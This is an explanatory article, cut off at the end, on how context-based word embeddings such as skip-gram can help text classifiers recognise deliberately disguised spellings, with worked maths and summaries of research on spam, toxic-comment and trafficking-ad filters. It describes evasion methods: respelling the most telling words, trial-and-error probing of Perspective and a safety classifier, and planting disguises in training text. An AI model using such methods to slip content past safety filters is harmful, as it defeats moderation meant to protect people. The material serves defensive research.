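# Context-based word embeddings as a defence against deliberately misspelled words in text classification

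## Disguised spellings and what they do to a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as spam or ordinary mail (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026), permitted or forbidden advertisements, and insults or harmless remarks. Most text classifiers depend heavily on which words occur in a message, so people who want to get a message past one respell the words that would give it away, changing "cash" to "@a$h", for example. A *disguised spelling* is a form of a word that somebody alters on purpose so that people can still read it but software does not match it. The *original word* is the ordinary spelling.

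Context-based word embeddings are one defence against this. Someone who writes "c@sh" tends to put it where "cash" would go, after "earn" or "free" and before "now". The embeddings describe each word using only its *context*, meaning the words within a fixed distance of it in the text, so both spellings should get nearly the same description. A classifier that uses those descriptions should then treat the two alike.

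### From words to numbers

The simplest way to turn a text into numbers for a classifier is to count how often each vocabulary word appears. If the vocabulary is "free", "cash", "now" and "meeting", the message "free cash now" becomes the list (1, 1, 1, 0). The message "free c@sh now" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), because "c@sh" is not in the vocabulary. The message "free now" produces the same list, so the classifier receives no sign of the disguised word.

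How much this matters depends on what the classifier does with the counts. Naive Bayes, the textbook method, treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. It compares how common the word is in known spam with how common it is in known ordinary mail, and multiplies the ratios:

odds of spam = prior odds × r(word 1) × r(word 2) × …, where r(word) = P(word | spam) / P(word | ordinary mail)

Suppose "free" is four times as common in spam as in ordinary mail, "cash" ten times and "now" twice. A classifier that starts from even odds and multiplies these ratios puts "free cash now" at 80 to 1 in favour of spam. Classifiers usually leave unknown words out of the product, so "free c@sh now" comes out at 8 to 1, which would still send it to the spam folder. But a real message also contains ordinary words that lower the odds of spam. If these divide the odds by 20, the plain version stands at 4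 to 1 for spam and the disguised version at 5 to 2 against, so changing one letter gets the message delivered.

Many later classifiers replace the slot for each word with a *word embedding*, or word vector: a list of numbers that represents the word, so that a program can compute how similar two words are. As a toy example, let "cash" be (3, 4), "money" (4, 3) and "Tuesday" (4, −3). The usual measure of likeness is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the directions of the vectors and not on their lengths:

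cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. All three toy vectors have length 5. The similarity between "cash" and "money" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The similarity between "cash" and "Tuesday" is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, which indicates that the words are unrelated. Some papers give cosine distance instead, which is one minus the similarity.

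Real vectors are longer. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022), Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues at New York University and Facebook used 200 numbers per word. To classify a post, they averaged the vectors of its words and gave the average to a simple statistical classifier, which predicted whether the post was begging for likes and comments.

Word vectors help with synonyms, since "money" now affects the classification of a message much as "cash" does, but they do not by themselves help with disguised spellings. An ordinary embedding is a lookup table from word forms to vectors, and it has no entry for a form that was absent from the training text or too rare in it. The classifier skips such an *out-of-vocabulary word* or gives it the same placeholder vector as every other unknown form, so it loses the information in the word.

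*Coverage* is the share of distinct word forms in a dataset that have a vector. The text "free cash free c@sh now" has four distinct forms, so if the embedding table lacks only "c@sh", coverage is three quarters. Each form counts once, however often it occurs, so a typo that appears once weighs as much as "free". A dataset with many different misspellings can therefore have low coverage even when most of the words in its text are ordinary.

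### Ten kinds of disguise

Bhalerao and colleagues listed ten types of disguised spelling, drawn from earlier research and public Facebook posts. They illustrated each type with the phrase "Please like and share", and the examples below are theirs.

| Type | What happens to the word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combined Unicode | A symbol goes between every two letters | l.i.k.e |
| Fake punctuation | Punctuation marks appear at random places inside the word | lik,e |
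| Neighboring key | A letter gives way to one beside it on the keyboard | Plwase, lime |
| Random spaces | Spaces split the word at random places | sha re |
| Replace Unicode | Look-alike characters replace letters | lîke |
| Space separation | A space goes between every two letters | l i k e |
| Tandem character obfuscation | Several characters together imitate one letter | SH/\RE |
| Transposition | Two adjacent letters change places | sahre |
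| Vowel repetition and deletion | Vowels double or disappear | likee, Pls |
| Zero-width space separation | An invisible character goes between letters | like (looks unchanged) |

A defence that learns one vector per spelling can handle some types of disguise much better than others. Before any counting or lookup, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into words, often at spaces and punctuation marks. "Sahre" stays a single word, so it can have its own vector. "L i k e" becomes four separate letters and "lik,e" becomes "lik" and "e", so neither disguised word can be given a single vector. Whether "c@sh" stays whole depends on how the tokenizer treats the "@".

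The "lime" in the table poses a different problem because it is a real word. It is already in the vocabulary, but its vector represents the fruit. Bhalerao and colleagues counted 26 entries in an English dictionary that differ from "like" by a single character.

Their list leaves out some disguises that people use. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023), a collection of toxic comments with disguised spellings written by real users, sorts those spellings into five groups. The groups include repeated letters of any kind ("stuppppid") and capitals that spell a second word inside the first ("democRATs"). Converting text to lower case, a routine first step, turns "democRATs" back into the ordinary word but removes the insult.

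Many people deliberately misspell words for reasons other than getting abuse or advertising past a filter. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), lists group identity, regional dialect, emphasis and the wish to avoid censorship among the reasons for unconventional spelling. The vocabulary that online communities have developed to avoid censorship is called "algospeak". Bhalerao and colleagues warn that some populations disguise words to protect themselves from surveillance or repressive governments, and they urge anyone deploying a defence to examine the ethics of the application first. A disguised spelling is weak evidence of bad intent, and a method that recovers the original word can serve a censor as readily as a spam filter.

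The number of variants is large. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a dictionary of more than 2 million word forms written by people and gathered from social platforms, grouped into more than 400,000 distinct sounds, or about five spellings per sound.

### How much damage a respelling does

Random misspellings do surprisingly little harm to some classifiers. Sperduti and Moreo recount a 2007 experiment in which errors in up to 40% of the words hurt topic classification less than the experimenters had expected. The experimenters guessed that most of the misspelled words carried little information and that enough informative ones remained intact. An adversary, however, deliberately misspells the informative words.

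Before testing their spelling corrector in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) measured how misspelling the words most indicative of spam affects a spam filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter on 700 emails, using counts of the 2,500 most frequent words, and it classified 98% of another 260 emails correctly. They then ranked the words by how much more probable each was in spam than in ordinary mail, and misspelled the highest-ranked ones in the test spam. Each misspelling was at most two edits from the original word, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one letter or swaps two adjacent letters. These misspellings reduced the filter's accuracy to 72%.

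The drop in accuracy was larger for the spam alone. Half of the 260 test emails were unaltered ordinary mail, so all of the lost accuracy came from the 130 spam emails. A drop of 26 percentage points on 260 emails is about 68 messages, so more than half of the spam that the filter used to catch got through.

Gong and colleagues also tried Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scored how toxic a comment was. The sentence "My thoughts are that people should stop being stupid" scored 86%. Changing "stupid" to "stup*d" lowered the score to 8%.

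That example was more striking than a typical case. Across 2,380 comments that Perspective had rated above 50%, misspelling the single most toxic word in each lowered the predicted toxicity by 32%. Two years earlier, in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) had found individual drops just as steep. The score for a sentence containing "stupid" fell from 86% to 2% when they wrote "st.upid", and the score for one containing "idiot" fell from 84% to 20% when they doubled the second "i".

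These numbers are now out of date. By 2022, Ye and colleagues found, Perspective gave the "idiiot" sentence 0.88 on a scale of 0 to 1, slightly more than the plain sentence had scored in 2017. Jigsaw has since decided to close the service, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day. But disguised spellings still reduced detection in 2022. When Ye and colleagues tested the improved Perspective on 1,339 toxic sentences, the share it recognised fell from 81.4% for the plain versions to 67.2% for versions with human-written disguises. A version of the language model RoBERTa did best on the plain sentences, at 91.5%, but recognised no more than 55.7% of the disguised ones, so accuracy on plain text was a poor guide to which system would best recognise disguised text.

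Disguised spellings still hurt recent classifiers, though less than earlier ones. *Baszta* (2026) reports on a Polish safety classifier tested with six kinds of disguise on 520 prompts. Its score, averaged over the categories of harmful content, fell from 0.496 to 0.405, and 8.7% of its decisions changed. For Korean, *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) breaks the errors down by type of disguise. A language model trained on disguised text still misjudged 27% of the examples with respellings by sound, 35% of those with altered spacing and syllable structure, and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emoji. It made more errors on disguises that break up the text than on those that swap one letter for another.

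Gong and colleagues' figures also call for caution because a program made their misspellings by altering letters at random positions. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Thai Le and colleagues found that 51.6% of the offensive respellings generated by TextBugger, a well-known attack program, occurred in Reddit comments and 7.1% in comments on online news. A defence can therefore do well against generated misspellings and still face different ones in use. The problem is worse for context-based vectors, because a spelling that nobody uses has no context to learn from.

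### What the adversary can change

In the basic case, the adversary changes only the spelling of words in their own messages and leaves the surrounding words as they would have been. The adversary has no access to the classifier's internals or its training text, but can submit a message, see what happens and try again. Hosseini and colleagues did this, altering words until the score dropped. They noticed that a respelling that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so an adversary could compile a dictionary of reliable disguises and stop experimenting. However, reusing a disguise in many messages also provides many examples of its context, which a context-based defence needs.

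A disguised spelling also has to stay readable, because it is of no use to a spammer if customers cannot read it. Ye and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each disguise could pass for its original word, and the workers rejected more than 30% of those that dropped letters or used special characters.

The problem gets harder when the adversary also rewrites the surrounding words. If "c@sh" appears mostly in phrases where nobody would write "cash", the two spellings no longer share a context, so there is no reason to expect their vectors to be close.

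The problem is harder still when the adversary can influence the training text. To learn vectors for disguised spellings, a platform needs text that contains them, and adversaries will have written some of that text. Somebody with enough accounts could plant "c@sh" in thousands of harmless sentences about bread. Hosseini and colleagues pointed out a related weakness in Perspective, whose website invited users to comment on its scores. They did not test it, but if the model learned from those comments, false ones could lead it to rate chosen phrases as harmless.

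An *adaptive adversary* knows the defence and changes behaviour in response to it. Hosseini and colleagues' trial and error comes close to this, but most of the other measurements used disguises fixed in advance. *Baszta* states explicitly that its tests cover the kinds of disguise its developers could generate, not an attacker who adapts.

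## How skip-gram gives two spellings of a word similar vectors

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, an observation called the *distributional hypothesis*. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which both tend to occur near words like "eye" and "examined". Two spellings of one word should be an easier case than two synonyms, since their meaning is the same.

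*Skip-gram* turns that observation into vectors by training each word's vector to predict the words around it. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced the variant explained here, skip-gram with negative sampling, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). It is part of the free software package word2vec.

### The training task

The program goes through the training text one word at a time and pairs each word with every word in its context. With a window of one word on each side, the message "deposit c@sh now" gives "c@sh" two pairs, (c@sh, deposit) and (c@sh, now). For each real pair, the program also makes k false ones, such as (c@sh, violin), by drawing random words from the vocabulary, called *negative samples* or noise words. The program then learns to tell real pairs from false ones. The only purpose of this task is to produce vectors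 that contain information about context.

Skip-gram gives every word a word vector v, used when the word is at the centre of the window, and a context vector u, used when it is a neighbour of another word. *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) suggests a reason for keeping both. Words rarely occur next to themselves, so the pair (dog, dog) should get a low score. With only one vector per word, that score would be the dot product of a vector with itself, which can never be negative.

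The program's estimate of the probability that a pair is real is σ(v · u), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A product of 0 means even odds. For one real pair and its k noise words, whose context vectors are z₁ to zₖ, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −ln σ(v · u) − ln σ(−v · z₁) − … − ln σ(−v · zₖ)

The first term is small when the program rates the real pair as likely, and the other terms are small when it rates the false pairs as unlikely. Goldberg and Levy point out that without the false pairs, the program could reach a perfect score by giving every word the same long vector, which would make every pair look real. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 false pairs per real pair useful for small training texts, and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones.

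### One step for "cash" and one for "c@sh"

After each real pair, the program moves the vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the word vector the rule is

new v = v + η (1 − σ(v · u)) u − η σ(v · z₁) z₁ − … − η σ(v · zₖ) zₖ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. So v moves towards the context vector of the real neighbour and away from those of the noise words. The worse the estimate was, the larger the move.

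In this example with invented numbers, the vectors have two dimensions, "deposit" has the context vector (1, 0), "violin" has the context vector (0, 1), and η is 0.5. Training starts from random word vectors. Suppose "cash" starts at (1, 0) and "c@sh" at (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.

The program reaches "deposit cash" and draws "violin" as its one noise word. The product of "cash" with "deposit" is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the program already gave the pair a high probability. It adds 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.13 of the "deposit" vector to "cash". The product with "violin" is 0, and σ(0) = 0.5, so the program subtracts 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the "violin" vector from "cash". "Cash" is now at (1.13, −0.25).

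Some pages later, the program reaches "deposit c@sh" and randomly draws "violin" again. This time the product with "deposit" is 0, so the program adds 0.25 of the "deposit" vector to the "c@sh" vector. The product with "violin" is 1, so it subtracts 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37 of the "violin" vector. "C@sh" is now at (0.25, 0.63).

The cosine similarity of the two spellings' vectors has gone from 0 to 0.16. Repeating the step for both spellings raises it to 0.59, and a second repeat raises it to 0.89. The program never compared "cash" with "c@sh". Their vectors moved in the same direction because both spellings appeared next to "deposit".

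This example keeps the context vectors fixed, but real training moves them too. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes that movement as a competition between the words of the training text, each pulling a given context vector towards its own word vector. "Cash" normally occurs far more often than "c@sh", so it has much more influence on the final position of the context vector of "deposit". The word vector of "c@sh" then moves towards context vectors that "cash" has largely positioned.

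### Why the letters make no difference

The update rule does not use a word's spelling. *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (Rong, 2014) describes the input as a list with one slot for each word in the vocabulary, holding a 1 in the current word's slot and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of word vectors picks out one row, and the training step changes only that row of the table. "Cash" might be row 812 and "c@sh" row 48,213. If "xqz77" replaced "c@sh" throughout the training text, the program would learn the same vector, apart from the effects of random starting values and random noise words.

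Skip-gram ignores spelling, which helps the defender because a heavy disguise is no harder to handle than a light one. "¢@$#" can get a vector as close to that of "cash" as "cahs" does, provided people use it in the same way. The disadvantage is that skip-gram can't use an obvious resemblance either. A human reader who has seen "c@sh" will understand "ca$h" at once, but the program has no vector for "ca$h" until that exact form appears in the training text. fastText is an exception because it builds vectors from pieces of the spelling.

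### Why a rare spelling can match a common one

"Cash" may be ten or a hundred times as common as "c@sh", but the two words can still end up with the same vector. The reason follows from a result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014), which gives the values that the products v · u tend towards.

For a word w and a context word c, #(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs in the training text, #(w) and #(c) are the numbers of pairs that contain each word, and N is the total number of pairs. Training uses (w, c) as a real pair #(w, c) times. It also draws k noise words for each of the #(w) pairs, and each draw has a probability of #(c)/N of being c, so (w, c) should occur as a false pair about k · #(w) · #(c) / N times.

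Let x stand for v · u. Each real pair pushes x up by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(x), and each false pair pushes it down by an amount proportional to σ(x). The two balance when

#(w, c) · (1 − σ(x)) = (k · #(w) · #(c) / N) · σ(x)

Since σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, this gives

x = ln [ #(w, c) · N / (#(w) · #(c)) ] − ln k

The first part of the right-hand side is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. A PMI of 0 means they occur together as often as expected by chance, and a PMI of ln 2, about 0.69, means twice as often. The values of PMI minus ln k can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Skip-gram searches for vectors whose products reproduce this table, so it factorises a matrix without ever constructing it.

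A word's own frequency drops out of its row. Rearranging the PMI gives

PMI(w, c) = ln [ (#(w, c) / #(w)) / (#(c) / N) ]

The fraction #(w, c) / #(w) is the share of w's pairs that contain c. If "c@sh" occurs a tenth as often as "cash" but has the same neighbours in the same proportions, then #(w, c) and #(w) are both a tenth as large, so the share is the same for both spellings. The usual software draws noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which changes the term for the context word but not this share.

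For example, an invented training text contains 100,000 word-context pairs, and "pay", "only" and "deposit" are each the context word in 1,000 of them. "Cash" is in 900 pairs, 300 with each of those three words. "C@sh" is in 90 pairs, 30 with each.

PMI(cash, pay) = ln [ 300 × 100,000 / (900 × 1,000) ] = ln 33.3 = 3.51

PMI(c@sh, pay) = ln [ 30 × 100,000 / (90 × 1,000) ] = ln 33.3 = 3.51

The other two columns give the same value, so both spellings have the row (3.51, 3.51, 3.51). With five noise words per real pair, the training target for every cell in both rows is 3.51 − ln 5 = 1.90.

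### How far the argument holds in practice

The derivation assumes that the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table exactly. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) states that this requires at least as many numbers per vector as there are words or contexts, and notes that later work has relaxed the requirement. Real vectors have a few hundred numbers for vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words, so their products can only approximate the table. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) writes the approximation as a weighted sum of squared errors, and Levy and Goldberg show that errors on frequent pairs carry more weight. On 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with five noise words per pair, they found that skip-gram's objective was 39% away from its best possible value when the vectors had 100 numbers, and 7% away when they had 1,000.

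Two spellings of one word can get similar vectors without reproducing the table exactly, even with the 200-number vectors that Bhalerao and colleagues used. Goldberg and Levy remark that if the context vectors stay fixed, learning the word vectors becomes logistic regression, whose loss has no false low points where training could get stuck. In that problem, a word's total count multiplies its whole loss, so the count doesn't change which vector gives the lowest loss. Two words with the same neighbours in the same proportions therefore have the same best vector, however few numbers the vectors contain.

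A real disguised spelling has neighbours similar to those of the original word, but not identical, and the theory is weaker for this case. Goldberg and Levy call the step from shared contexts to similar vectors "very hand-wavy" and say they don't really know why the method produces good vectors. In the later paper they still knew of no formal proof. *InfiniteWalk* mentions more recent explanations based on the geometry of the PMI table, but the practical way to find out whether a particular disguise gets a similar vector is to train the vectors and compare them.

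Mikolov and colleagues gave an early, unintended example when they listed the three nearest neighbours of "graffiti" in a skip-gram model trained on about 30 billion words: "spray paint", "grafitti" and "taggers". Nothing in the training data marked "grafitti" as a misspelling. It was probably accidental rather than deliberate, but skip-gram cannot distinguish the two. The other two neighbours aren't spellings of "graffiti", which is a problem the defence cannot avoid.

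### A spelling seen five times

A rare spelling has the same row as a common one only if its few examples contain the context words in their true proportions. Suppose the invented text also has a third spelling, "ca$h", which occurs five times and contributes one pair each time. Suppose too that its writers use it exactly as others use "cash", so that each pair is equally likely to contain "pay", "only" or "deposit". Five pairs cannot divide evenly among three words, and often one word is missing. The PMI of a missing pair is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A common remedy, *positive PMI*, replaces every negative value with 0. The table below uses positive PMI and lists every way the five pairs can divide among the three words.

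| How the five pairs divide | Chance | PMI row, largest first | Cosine similarity with "cash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 37% | 3.69, 3.69, 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 25% | 4.09, 3.00, 3.00 | 0.99 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 25% | 4.09, 3.69, 0 | 0.82 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 12% | 4.38, 3.00, 0 | 0.80 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 1% | 4.61, 0, 0 | 0.58 |

In 38% of cases, at least one context is missing and the similarity falls to 0.82 or lower, even though people are using "ca$h" in the same way. This is much less likely to happen to "c@sh" because it has 90 pairs. Its count with each context word would typically be between about 26 and 34, giving a PMI between 3.36 and 3.63.

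An example with only three contexts understates the problem, because in real text a word has hundreds of different neighbours, most of which make up a small share of its pairs. A context word that accounts for 1% of the pairs of "cash" has a 95% chance of not appearing among five pairs. If it appears once, its estimated share is 20%, which makes the PMI too high by ln 20, or 3.0. The chance of missing it is still 40% with 90 pairs, but almost zero with 900.

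Chance pairings also have a large effect. Suppose one of the five pairs is (ca$h, Tuesday), and "Tuesday" appears in only 100 of the 100,000 pairs. The PMI is then ln 200 = 5.30, well above the 3.51 for "cash" and "deposit". Levy and Goldberg note that PMI is known to overstate the associations of rare words, and they suspect that skip-gram suffers less from this because it gives frequent pairs more weight. That weighting can protect the vector for "Tuesday", which is also trained on many other pairs, but it can't do much for "ca$h", whose vector depends entirely on those five.

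A rare spelling also gets few updates, so its vector may still be near its random starting point when training stops. Jurafsky and Martin warn that word2vec can give different results on the same text because the starting vectors and noise words are random, and that single documents can strongly influence the results. To study word associations, they recommend training several times on resampled documents and averaging the results. The same precaution makes sense when checking whether a rare misspelling's vector is close to that of the original word.

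### Words that occur together and words that occur alike

Skip-gram gives "cash" and "c@sh" similar vectors when they have the same neighbours, even if the two never appear in the same message. They usually won't, since a spammer who disguises a word has little reason to write it plainly as well. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster et al., 2020) gives "terrible" and "horrible" as an example of words that hardly ever occur together but share most of their contexts, and calls this relation *second-order proximity*. *First-order proximity* is the relation between words that do occur together, like "polar" and "bear", or "deposit" and "cash".

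Skip-gram gives each word two vectors, a word vector and a context vector. "Deposit" often appears beside "cash", so training raises the dot product of the word vector of "cash" and the context vector of "deposit". The similarity between "cash" and "c@sh" is instead found between their word vectors.

This matters when somebody decides which vectors to give the classifier. The word2vec software discards the context vectors and keeps the word vectors. Another common practice is to add each word's two vectors together, which GloVe, a rival method that works from a table of counts, does by default. The product of two such sums is

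(v₁ + u₁) · (v₂ + u₂) = (v₁ · u₂ + u₁ · v₂) + (v₁ · v₂ + u₁ · u₂)

Levy and Goldberg conjecture that the first bracket reflects how often the two words occur together and the second reflects how much their contexts overlap. Schuster and colleagues see ample evidence for this and think the sum gives the two about equal weight. The first bracket is mostly unhelpful for finding disguised spellings, because it moves "deposit" closer to "cash" but does little to move it closer to a disguised spelling that never appears beside it. Using the word vectors alone therefore looks like the better choice.

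### What has to be true of a disguise

The method can work on a particular misspelling if the tokenizer keeps it as one token, the training text contains it often enough, and the words around it resemble those around the original word.

Skip-gram learns one vector per token, so a misspelled word gets its own vector only if the tokenizer keeps it whole. If the tokenizer splits the misspelling, only its fragments get vectors, and each fragment's vector mixes the contexts of every word that produces the same fragment. Training on more text doesn't separate those contexts.

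The usual software sets a minimum number of times a word must occur to get a vector. Mikolov and colleagues discarded words that occurred fewer than 5 times in a billion words of news, and Levy and Goldberg set the limit at 100 for Wikipedia. Goldberg and Levy point out that the word2vec code deletes rare words before it forms the word-context pairs. A disguised spelling below the limit gets no vector and also disappears from the contexts of its neighbours, so "deposit c@sh now" becomes "deposit now".

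A spelling can pass the limit and still have a poor vector, as the five sightings of "ca$h" showed. Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, doubt that leaving misspellings in the training text is enough, because most would be too rare to get useful vectors. That objection is fair for accidental typos, which take many forms, but weaker for a disguise that spammers have found to work and use repeatedly. But an adversary can also vary disguises on purpose. If the 900 pairs of "cash" in the invented text were spread evenly over 180 spellings, each spelling would have five pairs.

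The condition about neighbours can fail even when the adversary doesn't try to break it (deliberately changed contexts are a separate and worse problem). "Cash" occurs in news reports beside "flow" and "register", and hardly anyone disguises it there. A training text that is mostly news would therefore give "cash" a different row from "c@sh", even if spammers used the two spellings identically. Disguised neighbours also cause problems, because the context word "m@ke" in "m@ke c@sh f@st" has a separate column from "make". Short vectors reduce this problem, because "m@ke" and "make" will have similar context vectors if they occur around the same words, but both need enough examples.

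A disguise that is already a word, such as "lime" for "like", shares its row with the ordinary uses of that word, so the shares in the row are an average:

share of c among the pairs of "lime" = a × (share for "like") + (1 − a) × (share for the fruit)

Here a is the fraction of those pairs that come from uses of "lime" as a disguised spelling of "like". If a is 5%, the vector for "lime" stays close to where the fruit sense alone would put it, and it gives a classifier almost no information about the intended word in "lime and share".

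### "Cash" and "card"

Skip-gram gives similar vectors to any two words that people use in the same way, even if they are different words. If we add "card" to the invented text with 900 pairs (400 with "pay", 400 with "only" and 100 with "deposit"), its row is (3.79, 3.79, 2.41) and its cosine similarity with "cash" is 0.98. By chance, some versions of "ca$h" in the table reached only 0.82 or less, so a different word can be closer to "cash" than a respelling of it.

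The example is exaggerated, because real text has contexts that suit only one of the two words, such as "swipe", which people do with a card but not with cash. The tendency is still real, and the width of the window affects which words get similar vectors. Jurafsky and Martin recount an experiment by Levy and Goldberg with "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on each side, the nearest words were the names of other fictional schools. With five words on each side, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood", which are on the same topic but could not replace "Hogwarts" in a sentence. A disguised spelling can replace its original, so a narrow window suits it better, though such a window will also favour "card".

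The harm this does depends on the classifier's job. A filter for begging or scam posts may benefit, since requests for card payments are often as suspicious as requests for cash. The risk is greater when a forbidden word and a permitted one occur in similar sentences. For example, people write both "what an idiot" and "what an athlete", so a filter for insults has to separate "idiot" from "athlete" by differences in their other contexts. A word's nearest neighbours also don't provide a ready list of its respellings, because cosine similarity alone doesn't show whether a close neighbour of "cash" is a disguised spelling, a synonym or another way to pay.

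## Training the vectors on the adversary's own kind of text

Skip-gram can learn a vector for "@a$h" only from text that contains it. Such spellings are rare in Wikipedia and news reports, so anyone building this defence has to collect the kind of text the classifier will screen, including text by people trying to get past it.

Two research groups trained word vectors on online escort advertisements, which they wanted to screen for signs of sex trafficking. US federal law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that is brought about by force, fraud or coercion, or that involves a minor. Most escorts advertise voluntarily, but traffickers post advertisements among theirs. Police search the advertisements for known keywords, so traffickers disguise those words or switch to new ones.

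Tong, Jones and colleagues (2017) took this approach in *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models* and gave "cash" and "@a$h" as an example of two spellings that should get similar vectors. Wang, Laber and colleagues (2019) did the same with less text in *Sex Trafficking Detection with Ordinal Regression Neural Networks* and published more of their settings.

### The labelled advertisements

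Both groups tested their classifiers on Trafficking-10k, Tong and colleagues' dataset of advertisements from the United States and Canada. Three specialists in trafficking detection rated how suspicious the ads were, on a seven-point scale from "certainly no" to "certainly yes". Tong and colleagues counted 3,257 suspected ads and 6,992 others.

These labels are opinions, and the specialists did not always agree. On a shared set of 1,000 ads, pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time. Agreement with two police officers, who rated smaller samples, was 62%. Most of the suspicious ratings were also mild. Of the 12,350 ads in the copy that Wang and colleagues used, 4,054 were rated suspicious, 3,515 of them at the weakest of the three suspicious levels and only 82 at the strongest. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (Rodriguez Perez, 2023), a review of the field, notes that some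 ads with exactly the same text have conflicting labels, so a classifier that reads only the text must get at least one of each such pair wrong.

Some later researchers have avoided asking experts to judge the text. *Context-specific language modeling for human trafficking detection from online advertisements* (Shahrokh Esfahani, Cafarella and colleagues, 2019) labels ads by checking their phone numbers against a database of numbers linked to trafficking victims. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) uses ads from Backpage, an advertising site that US authorities closed in 2018, and tries to identify ads by the same author instead of labelling each one as trafficking or not.

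### What the advertisements added to the vocabulary

Tong and colleagues found 106,954 distinct word forms in Trafficking-10k. The average ad has 137 words, so the dataset has about 1.4 million words, or one distinct form for every 13 words. Ready-made GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia covered 49.7% of the forms. Tong and colleagues then trained 100-dimensional skip-gram vectors on one million unlabelled escort ads. These covered 94.9% of the forms, reducing the number without a vector from about 54,000 to about 5,500. The million ads did not include the labelled ones, so the high coverage did not come from training on the test data.

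This is good evidence for the choice of training text, but it doesn't show how many disguised spellings gained a vector. Tong and colleagues did not count the disguises separately, and escort ads also contain prices, phone numbers, nicknames and emojis that are rare in Wikipedia. Their tokenizer may also have widened the gap. If it left punctuation attached to words, "now!!" would count as missing from GloVe even though "now" was there.

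A poor vector also raises coverage as much as a good one. Tong and colleagues expected "cash" and "@a$h" to have similar vectors, but they did not report the cosine similarity for that pair or for any other disguised spelling and its original. Wang and colleagues did not report such similarities either.

### Averaged vectors against a police keyword list

Tong and colleagues gave the same three types of simple classifier different descriptions of each ad. One description recorded which of 108 keywords, supplied by law enforcement officers, the ad contained. Another was the average of the ad's word vectors. They compared the results mainly by *weighted accuracy*, which gives suspected and unsuspected ads equal importance:

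weighted accuracy = ½ × (share of suspected ads flagged + share of other ads cleared)

Flagging everything, or nothing, scores 50%.

| Classifier | 108 keywords | Averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 72.2% |
| Linear support vector machine | 69.5% | 70.3% |
| Random forest | 67.0% | 67.3% |

With logistic regression, the vectors raised *recall*, the share of suspected ads flagged, from 46.8% to 50.6%. The other two classifiers gained less than one percentage point. A neural network that processed the word vectors in order instead of averaging them reached 74.5%, and human judges reached 83.7%.

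It is hard to say how much of the gain came from handling misspellings. The average uses every word that has a vector, while the keyword list uses only 108 words, so the vectors would probably have had an advantage even without misspellings. A classifier based on counts of all the words would be a fairer baseline.

Tong and colleagues did test word-counting classifiers, but the results look misprinted. Their table lists a recall of 15.2% for all three. With that recall, weighted accuracy can be at most (15.2 + 100) / 2 = 57.6%, which would require clearing every unsuspected ad, but the table lists 71.1% for logistic regression and 71.2% for the support vector machine. It also lists a precision of 63.2% for all three, meaning that 63.2% of the flagged ads were suspected ones. The rest were false alarms, which would lower the true weighted accuracy to about 55.5%. The same calculation reproduces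 the 69.9% and 72.2% listed for keywords and vectors under logistic regression, so that comparison looks sound.

The conclusion depends on which figure is misprinted. Averaged vectors were far better than word counts if the recall is correct, but about one point better if the 71.1% is correct.

Later results suggest that keyword-based methods can do well on this dataset. *Identification and detection of human trafficking using language models* (2019) describes a system that automatically selects keywords from the ads and beats earlier models that used both text and images. Rodriguez Perez lists its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, as 0.696, compared with 0.665 for Tong and colleagues' full system. The comparison is not quite fair, because the keyword system left out the ads that the specialists had rated "unsure", which are presumably hard to classify.

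### What the vectors contributed in the second system

Wang and colleagues trained their vectors on about 168,000 ads from Backpage and another escort site, TNABoard. Each vector had 128 numbers, and the window was five words. A word had to occur at least five times to get a vector. They went through the ads 50 times and used 100 noise words per real pair, far more than the 5 to 20 that Mikolov and colleagues had found useful for small training sets. A neural network then took the vectors of each ad in order and predicted the ad's rating on the seven-point scale.

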